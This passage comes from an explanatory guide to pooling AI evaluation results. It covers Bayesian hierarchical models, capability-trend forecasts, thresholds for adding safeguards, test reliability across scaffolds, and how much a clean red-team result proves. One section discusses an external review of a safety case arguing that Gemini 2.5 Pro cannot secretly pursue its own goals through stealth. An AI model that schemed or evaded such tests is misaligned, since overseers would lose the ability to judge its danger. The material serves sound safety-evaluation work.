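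Suppose, for illustration, that AISI's and Lyptus's recent rates are independent and each has a standard error of 0.3 doublings per year. Their mean is 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. The range for another suite of the same general kind depends mostly on how much true growth rates vary between suites:

| Assumed spread in growth between suites (doublings per year) | 95% range for the doubling time on a new suite |
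|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 to 6.3 months |
| 0.25 | 3.9 to 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 3.3 to 11 months |

Two sources cannot determine which row is right.

All these ranges describe growth before April 2026. AISI considered it unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In December, after the Zero Energy results, it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow. It would be easy to add a second growth rate to the model for the period since April, but the systems that could inform it solve nearly every task. Their results can rule out slow growth, but the prior would almost entirely determine the upper limit on the new rate.

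## From a pooled estimate to a forecast or a decision

People usually commission a pooled analysis to help them make a choice, such as whether to release an AI system, add safeguards or pay for more tests. The same fitted model can support different choices, depending on which of its outputs they use.

### The average, a tested suite and a new suite

In the earlier example, an AI system succeeded in 0 of 5, 2 of 10, 6 of 10 and 30 of 60 attempts on four suites, and the common distribution was Beta(3, 7). Suppose the system's developer has promised extra safeguards if the true success rate exceeds 25%.

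The promise might refer to suite 2, where the system succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Updating the common distribution with that result gives a posterior of Beta(5, 15), with a mean of 25% and a 95% interval of 9% to 46%. The raw score of 20% is below the threshold, but the true rate has a 0.47 probability of being above it.

The promise might instead refer to similar tasks that nobody has tested, such as those a real attacker would face. The analyst then needs the *predictive distribution* for the rate on a new suite:

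$$p(\theta_{\text{new}}\mid y)=\iint \text{Beta}\big(\theta_{\text{new}};\,km,\,k(1-m)\big)\;p(m,k\mid y)\,dm\,dk.$$

If $m$ and $k$ are known, this is the common distribution, Beta(3, 7). Its 95% range is 8% to 60%, and the probability of being above the threshold is 0.60. That probability is higher than for suite 2 because suite 2's low score lowers only the estimate for suite 2.

Published syntheses often report only the average rate over all such suites, $m$. With enough suites, the interval for $m$ becomes very narrow, but the range for a new suite stays almost as wide as before. A reader who mistakes the interval for $m$ for the range for a new suite will be far too confident about untested tasks.

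The next table also shows what happens if $k$ is still 10 but the analyst has to estimate $m$ from the four results, starting from a uniform prior.

| Quantity | Probability above 25% if m is known to be 0.3 | If m is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all suites | 1 | 0.91 |
| Suite 2 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| A new suite | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The probabilities for suite 2 and the new suite rise because the data put $m$ nearer 0.38.

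### The probability at which to act

A probability of 0.47 does not settle whether to add safeguards. That depends on the costs. Let $L$ be the cost of missing a real danger divided by the cost of a false alarm. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of danger exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should act when the probability exceeds 50%. The promise then requires safeguards if it refers to a new suite (0.60) but not if it refers to suite 2 (0.47). A developer who has not said which quantity the threshold applies to can choose the more convenient one afterwards.

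Most people would consider a missed danger far worse than a false alarm, which lowers the threshold for acting. The last column below shows how many attempts on a new suite would all have to fail to bring the probability below that threshold, with $m$ and $k$ known.

| Cost of a missed danger relative to a false alarm | Act above | Failures in a row needed to avoid acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
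| 4 | 20% | 7 |
| 100 | 1% | 22 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same rule to set how much evidence a test must supply. If danger and safety seem equally likely before the test and $L$ is 100, the test has to reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 100.

The rule treats every rate above 25% as equally bad, so an analyst who cares how far the rate exceeds the threshold should average the loss over the whole posterior. The rule also assumes the posterior is correct. Because pooling can hide a high rate in one suite by pulling its estimate toward the others, the analyst should check the decision with a model that allows a suite to differ sharply from the rest.

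### Forecasting the next AI system

To forecast a system that nobody has tested, the analyst can give the abilities in an item response model the same kind of time trend as in the joint cyber model, a straight line in release date with scatter around it. For a line fitted by least squares to $n$ systems released at dates $t_i$, the variance of a prediction at date $t$ is

$$s^2\left[1+\frac1n+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2}\right],$$

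where $s$ is the estimated scatter. The 1 is for the new system's own scatter, and the last term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

The forecast is almost useless with few systems. Suppose the older, original and newer systems in the three-system example, with abilities of 0, 0.85 and 1.29, were released at one-year intervals. The line predicts an ability of 2.0 for a system released a year after the newest, or a 58% success rate on suite B. The 90% interval for that rate runs from 17% to 90%, even though this calculation treats the three abilities as exactly known.

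Epoch AI publishes forecasts of this kind for its capabilities index, using data from September 2026. It fits a line to the scores of the 13 reasoning systems that set a record on release, and finds growth of 14 points a year. Reasoning systems are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. For its intervals, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter around each line. For a record-setting system released on 12 November 2026, the trend gives 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. By January 2027 the interval is 10 points wide, equal to nearly nine months of growth at the fitted rate.

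These intervals apply only to systems that set a record. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, scored 153.9, about six points below the interval for that date. To forecast one developer's next release, an evaluator needs a trend fitted to that developer's systems.

Intervals of this kind don't allow for a change in the trend. Systems without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. Extending their trend to June 2026 would have given a predicted score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

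### Checking forecasts against what followed

In November 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best systems were gaining 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Two systems that appear on both their scale and Epoch's index can serve as fixed points for converting between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and an index score of 130, and GPT-5 has 2.65 and 150. One unit therefore equals about 24 index points, so the forecast is 13 points a year, with a range of 11 to 16.

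Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives a score of 161 for 9 June 2026, with a range of 159 to 163. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, so the forecast was 1.5 points too low, or about six weeks of progress. By mid-August no newer system had beaten that score, and the forecast for that date was almost a point too high. These errors are small for a forecast ten to twelve months ahead, but they are weak evidence for the accuracy of the extrapolation to October 2028, which puts the best system at 4.4 units, or about 192 on the index.

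Part of the error may come from changes in the scale, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier Epoch analysis and 153.06 in the September 2026 data. A forecaster should therefore save the version of the data behind each forecast and say in advance which version will be used to score it.

One success is weak evidence for a method, so forecasters also test methods on past data. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest cut-off date, the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning systems. A straight line fitted to the data before then slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this kind of test many times. It fitted eight curves to the systems released up to a cut-off date, predicted the later ones, then moved the cut-off forward by one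 system and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off.

On three of four measures of capability, the best method fitted one line to reasoning systems and another to the rest. The comparison gives this method an unfair advantage, because a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that a new line was about to begin. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could not determine the growth rate precisely. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allowed five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A forecast for a biology or cybersecurity suite should therefore be checked against that suite's own history.

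Trying to detect a break in the trend as it happens can produce false alarms. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one.

The typical error measures only the accuracy of the central forecast. To test the intervals, the forecaster counts how many held-out systems fall inside them, but this takes more systems than are usually available. If intervals labelled 90% really contained only 60% of outcomes, three held-out systems would still all fall inside them 22% of the time.

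### What to test next

More attempts on existing tasks help only if those tasks are the main source of uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* makes this precise for leaderboards of AI agents. Suppose an evaluator runs each AI system on $n$ tasks with each of $h$ scaffolds. The reliability of the resulting ranking, where 1 is perfect, is $V/(V+E)$. Here $V$ is the variance in ability between AI systems, and $E$ is the error variance:

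$$E=\frac{V_{\text{task}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{h}+\frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{nh}.$$

The first term reflects systems that are unusually good at particular tasks, the second reflects systems that suit particular scaffolds, and the third is the remaining noise. Adding more tasks does not change the second term.

The paper estimated these variances for nine benchmarks, most of which had results from only two scaffolds. It also measured how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the same AI systems on the same tasks agree. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking by no more than about 0.10 on any benchmark, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

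With an agreement of 0.151, an evaluator would need to average over about 17 scaffolds to rank systems on the same tasks with a reliability of 0.75. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Rankings of fixed combinations of AI system and scaffold already had a reliability of at least 0.935. An evaluator who cares only about the product a developer will release can therefore test it with its own scaffold, but one who is worried about what outsiders could build around the system needs to test it with several scaffolds.

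Spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks also helps. Using all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The invented suites show the same effect. If an evaluator can run 40 attempts to estimate the average rate, with $m$ at 0.3 and $k$ at 10, the standard error is 15 percentage points with one suite, 10 with four and 8 with eight. This comparison assumes that new suites cost nothing to build, which is rarely true of dangerous-capability tests.

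The benchmark results apply to rankings, while a safety threshold usually concerns an absolute score. A better scaffold can raise every system's score without changing the ranking, and in the paper, absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks.

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* describes software from AISI that ends testing when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. In nine trial configurations, each with about 2,000 planned attempts, the software would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method requires exchangeable tasks in random order. If the success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider, so that testing continues long enough to catch rare successes.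 None of the nine configurations had a rate that low, so AISI tested this safeguard separately. In a simulation, intervals with a nominal coverage of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

For a small, expensive suite, it is more practical to stop when further results are unlikely to change the decision than to aim for a width of 5 points, which would take about 1,400 attempts on suite 2. Suppose the developer adds safeguards when the probability is above 20%. Suite 2's probability is 47%, so the developer would add them, and it would take seven failures in a row to reverse that decision. Under the model, such a run has an 18% chance, so a few more attempts may be worth paying for if the safeguards are expensive.

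Stopping an evaluation early does not distort a Bayesian posterior, which depends on the results and the prior but not on the reason for stopping. This holds only if the source reports every attempt.

### What a clean result can show

Sceptics doubt that such calculations can support a claim of safety, and Kaur's analysis of clean results gives them a strong argument. Suppose an AI system produces harmful output on a share $p$ of test prompts if it is dangerous, and on half that share if it is acceptable. After $n$ independent prompts with no harmful output, the odds of danger are multiplied by

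$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

| Harm rate if dangerous | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on it is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, but for a rate of 1 in 1,000 it lowers the odds of danger by only 23%. The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

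These figures depend on the alternative chosen. If an acceptable system never produced harmful output, the evaluator would need half as many prompts, but still about 23,000 for a tenfold change at 1 in 10,000. Clusters of similar prompts would increase the number needed.

Kaur does not conclude that testing is futile, because a better test can replace a larger one. Suppose a campaign by skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a system is dangerous by nine, the same reduction as about 4,400 prompts would give at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These rates are illustrative. To estimate the 90%, a laboratory has to run the same campaign on a system known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report the result. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers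 try a hundred prompts.

Partial pooling does not remove this limit. Five clean suites of 500 prompts count as 2,500 prompts only if the harm rate is the same on all of them, and they bound the rate only on prompts like those in the suites. Kaur points out that the rate in real use could be anything unless some assumption links it to the test. In a hierarchical model that assumption is exchangeability, and clean results cannot test it.

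### An outside review that left out the numbers

A second objection comes from people who tried formal weighing on a real case. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It relied on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, the model's knowledge of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining the safety case.

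Two of them judged how much more probable the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but wrote that "the outputs were not directly useful". They gave no numerical estimates in the main report because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. They found moderate support for the claim that the system lacked top human-level stealth on these tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

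This evidence is about likelihoods that two people assigned by judgement, not about a hierarchical model fitted to counts. It is still relevant because both approaches require the same kind of judgement to get from a test to real use.

Modellers can reply that someone has to combine the evidence anyway, and that words such as "moderate" also imply weights, which readers cannot inspect. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the uncertainty is large. Most of the company thresholds it reviews describe dangerous abilities in words, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and are only weakly linked to evidence. Nobody can say how close a success rate of 47% is to such a threshold. The paper proposes Bayesian networks, which link test results to attackers' behaviour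 and harm through explicit probabilities, and illustrates the approach with phishing.

Rough numbers can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose "moderate" support means that the evidence cuts the odds of danger by a factor of between 3 and 10. Starting from even odds, the probability of danger is then between 9% and 25%. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should be treated as dangerous whenever that probability is above about 1%, so the decision is the same across the whole range. If the range had included 1%, the calculation would have shown which judgement to investigate further.

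The reply does not refute the reviewers' main point. Evaluators can use a model to see how much a conclusion depends on whether the tests measure the right thing, but they have to establish by other means whether the tests do. Formal weighing is therefore best used to find the assumptions that could change a decision, and a report should give the decision under each plausible set of assumptions.

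### A checklist for a published synthesis

1. **Quantity.** Does the headline number describe an average, one tested suite or a new suite? Is it a rate per attempt or over several attempts?
2. **Counts.** Are the successes and trials given in the same unit? Kaur found that Anthropic's report on Claude 2 counted 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts but had sampled five responses to each, so readers cannot work out the rate per response.
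3. **Overlap.** Could two of the results come from the same run, the same tasks or closely related AI systems?
4. **Links.** If the synthesis compares suites or AI systems, which shared results connect them?
5. **Prior.** How far do the main conclusions move under other reasonable priors for the between-suite spread?
6. **Conflict.** What happens when each source is left out in turn? Did the authors look for faults in low scores as carefully as in high ones?
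7. **Set-up.** How many scaffolds and token budgets do the results cover, and does the conclusion claim more than that?
8. **Clean results.** Is there an upper bound on the harm rate? Did the same procedure succeed against a system known to have the capability?
9. **Decision.** Who chose the threshold and the relative costs, and did they do so before seeing the results?
10. **Forecast.** Is there a dated interval, a saved version of the data and a record of how earlier forecasts did?
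11. **Expiry.** Which new result, or which new AI system, would make the conclusion out of date?
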